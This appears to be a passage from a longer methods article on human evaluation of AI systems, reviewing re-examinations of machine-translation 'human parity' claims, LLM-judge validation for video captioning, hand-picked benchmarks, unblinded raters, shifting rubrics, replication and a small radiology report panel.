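Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that only half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences came from Chinese news. The other half were translations of English articles, which the system translated back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and by their measure the original Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary.

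Two professional translators and three bilingual language-processing researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations. The raters saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| Source text and raters | Human translation | Microsoft | Human significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
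| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | no |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | no |

Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' published grades using only the sentences originally written in Chinese. On these, the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine translation, by about 5 points out of 100. The claim of parity therefore depended partly on including source text that was itself a translation.

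The evidence on expertise is weaker. The professionals saw a wider gap than the researchers and agreed with each other more (kappa 0.254, against 0.130), but comparing two people with three can't show whether training or personal habits caused these differences. The five also included no crowd workers.

### Single sentences and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context. They hired professional translators to choose between a human translation and Microsoft's machine translation, using only articles originally written in Chinese. The translators compared single sentences in some cases and whole articles in others. One group saw the Chinese and judged accuracy, while another saw only the English and judged how well it read.

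| Judgement | Text shown | Human preferred | Tie | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | single sentences | 41.4% | 9.1% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy | whole articles | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Fluency | single sentences | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Fluency | whole articles | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

Even professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between the human and machine translations when they rated single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they rated whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that the name keeps changing.

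Excluding ties, the raters preferred the human translation for accuracy in 45.5% of their choices between sentences and 58.4% of their choices between articles. If the choices were independent, a shift this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. But they were not fully independent, because the sentence figures come from only two translators and the article figures from four. Läubli and colleagues also say they expected the human translation to be better.

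The two groups then combined and extended their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author marked errors in human and machine translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were which. At least one error appeared in 81 of the human translations and 118 of the machine translations. Word order was wrong in one human translation and 17 machine translations.

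The researchers also ordered a second professional translation, which an editor revised heavily to make it read well. This version left out more of the meaning than the first, and raters comparing whole articles no longer found the human translation significantly more accurate than the machine's. So the result depended on which professional translation the raters compared with the machine's.

These re-examinations were small, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledge. They could still challenge an evaluation with 25,200 grades because they changed its design, and more grades of the same kind could not have corrected a problem with the design. A larger evaluation later supported them. In 2018, WMT's raters scored a machine above the human translation from English to Czech. In 2019, WMT used only original source texts and showed sentences in order, and the human translation scored significantly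 higher than the same machine.

### Testing the claims again in 2019

WMT's 2019 evaluation led to new claims that machines had equalled or beaten human translators. Its raters were still crowd workers and researchers, so Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, repeated part of the comparison using professional translators and some non-translators as raters. These raters ranked translations of about 300 sentences per language pair and could consult the whole source document.

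| Languages | Claim at WMT 2019 | Professionals' result |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | machine better | no significant difference |
| English to Russian | equal | human better |
| German to English | equal | human better than the machine, but a second human translation was not |

For Russian, the non-translators also significantly preferred the human version, so a lack of professional training alone can't explain the original result. For German to English, WMT had asked raters to grade the machine translation and a human translation against a reference, which was another human translation. The reference's wording was much closer to the machine's than to the other human translation's, which probably helped the machine. The professionals, who worked from the German source, preferred the other human translation to both the machine's and the reference.

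The remaining claim of parity, for English to German, is weaker than it sounds. Excluding ties, the professionals preferred the human translation in 222 of 432 choices, or 51%. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 56%, so either translation could still be modestly better. To show equivalence, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

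### Captions rated without the videos

A panel can also be given the wrong material. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe video clips with sound. They used 250 ordinary clips and another 250 whose soundtrack they had replaced with one that didn't fit the picture. A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded each caption from 0 to 1 against written descriptions of the sounds and the picture. Captions from one of the models studied, Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged 60% for sound on the ordinary clips but 23% on the altered ones.

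To validate the judge, two graduate students graded 200 captions using the same rubric. They read the captions and the written descriptions but did not watch the clips. The Spearman correlation between their grades and the judge's was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture.

This shows that Qwen3-32B compares a caption with a written description much as a person would, but not that a highly rated caption matches the video. People wrote the sound descriptions, but GPT-4.1 drafted the picture descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them and corrected them where necessary. If a description left out a dog in the background, the students and the judge might both treat a caption that mentioned the dog as wrong.

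The correlation for sound may also overstate how reliable the judge is. Half of the 200 captions came from ordinary clips and half from altered ones, and the scores for sound differ greatly between these halves. As with simple and complicated X-rays, telling the two groups apart raises a judge's correlation even if it is less reliable within each. Selvakumar and colleagues could check this by reporting a correlation for each half. They also give no figure for how closely the two students agreed.

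The main finding probably holds, because a drop from 60% to 23% is too large for a few faulty descriptions to explain. But if two systems differed by 2 or 3 points, such faults could change which one ranked higher. In a better check, the students would watch perhaps 50 clips with the sound on and grade the captions before reading the descriptions. The thirteen listeners in the speaking-style study described earlier heard the recordings, so their choices tested whether the captions fitted the sound.

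### Hand-picked examples

Picking examples by hand is a good way to find types of error. The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), collects 3,456 inputs that current systems translate badly. For each input, at least eight of ten automatic translations had to break a rule that the contributor had written for it. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine Czech word for nurse when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." This shows that strong systems can still make this mistake, but Zouhar and colleagues state that their examples are not meant to measure how well a system translates typical text.

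Spot-checks mislead when hand-picked examples are presented as typical. If 2% of a system's 5,000 captions are bad, a critic could fill several pages with real examples from the 100 failures, and the developer could do the same with the 4,900 successes.

In *A SAM2 and VLM-Based Automatic Radiological Reporting System for Pneumothorax Detection*, three radiologists involved in the study reviewed sample reports about air around the lungs. Such a review can reveal faults, but it can't show how often the reports are right. The paper gives no scores and leaves a proper evaluation to future work, which would use reports by the three radiologists on at least 100 scans.

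### Unblinded authors and changing rubrics

Hiding the source of each output matters most when the raters have a stake in the result. The six radiologists in the X-ray study were co-investigators on a team that had proposed one of the four scores. Because they didn't know which score had selected a report, they couldn't easily favour their team's score. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, five trained radiologists likewise judged 300 randomly chosen cases without knowing which report the model had written.

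Hiding each caption's source from the panel does not help if the researchers change the rubric after seeing the results. Suppose two captioning systems are equally good, and a panel grades accuracy, coverage and fluency. If the researchers test each criterion at the 5% level and report only the best result, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, assuming the three tests are independent. If they also try a second set of weights or exclude a strict rater, the chance rises further.

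When two translations are nearly tied, the result is especially easy to change. In the RATE study by Popov, Negodin and colleagues, professionals graded the machine system Dubformer higher for accuracy and the human translator higher for fluency, so a researcher who decided after the grading how much each criterion counted could determine the winner.

When a rubric turns out to be flawed, the researchers should say what they changed, regrade every system under the new rules and publish both sets of results. Grading a fresh sample is better still, because they can't have fitted the new rules to it.

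### Repeating a human evaluation

A second panel should be able to follow the same procedure and reach a similar result, but researchers often can't attempt this. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for published language-processing evaluations to repeat. Only 13% of the papers they examined were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable.

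Repeating an evaluation in nearly the same way may still change a close result. Hassan and colleagues ran theirs three times on the same sentences, with almost the same raters and over 600 grades per system each time. Microsoft's best systems were significantly better than human-corrected machine translation in the first round, but not in the second or third. The older online translation systems were the worst in all three rounds.

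Comparing a new system's grades with old ones is also risky. Zouhar and colleagues note that separate rating projects do not share a common scale, so researchers have to rate the older systems again alongside the new one. This year's panel might give a 75 to the same text that last year's panel gave an 80.

### How to read a reported panel

In *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation*, two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, graded summaries of the changes between two X-rays. The summaries covered 25 randomly selected pairs of images and came from an older system and two versions of a new one. The median grade out of 5 was 2 for the older system and 3 for each new version, and the paper concludes that radiologists consider the new approach better.

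It is reassuring that the cases were random and that the raters were qualified and saw the images. But the grades overlap considerably. The middle half ran from 1 to 3 for the older system and from 2 to 4 for one of the new versions. The medians pool the two radiologists' grades, so they don't show whether both radiologists preferred the new system. The sample is also far too small to distinguish between the two new versions.

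The scale's wording raises a bigger doubt about whether the reported change, from a grade of 2 to a 3, is an improvement. A 2 means a discrepancy that is unlikely to affect the patient's care, while a 3 means a minor discrepancy "with clinical impact". Even if a 3 is better, at least half of the new system's grades still recorded a discrepancy, so the result would not show that the summaries are fit for use.

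For any panel, a reader should check how the researchers chose the items and whether the raters saw the original picture, sound or source text. The report should say who the raters were, what they knew about the systems, and whether they graded independently. It should also include the full rubric and say when the researchers finalized it. Any average should have an interval that accounts for differences between raters as well as between items, and any claim that two systems are equal should specify a margin.

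Individual grades, together with the items graded, are the most useful thing researchers can publish. Toral and colleagues could separate originally Chinese sentences from translated ones only because Hassan and colleagues had released their data.
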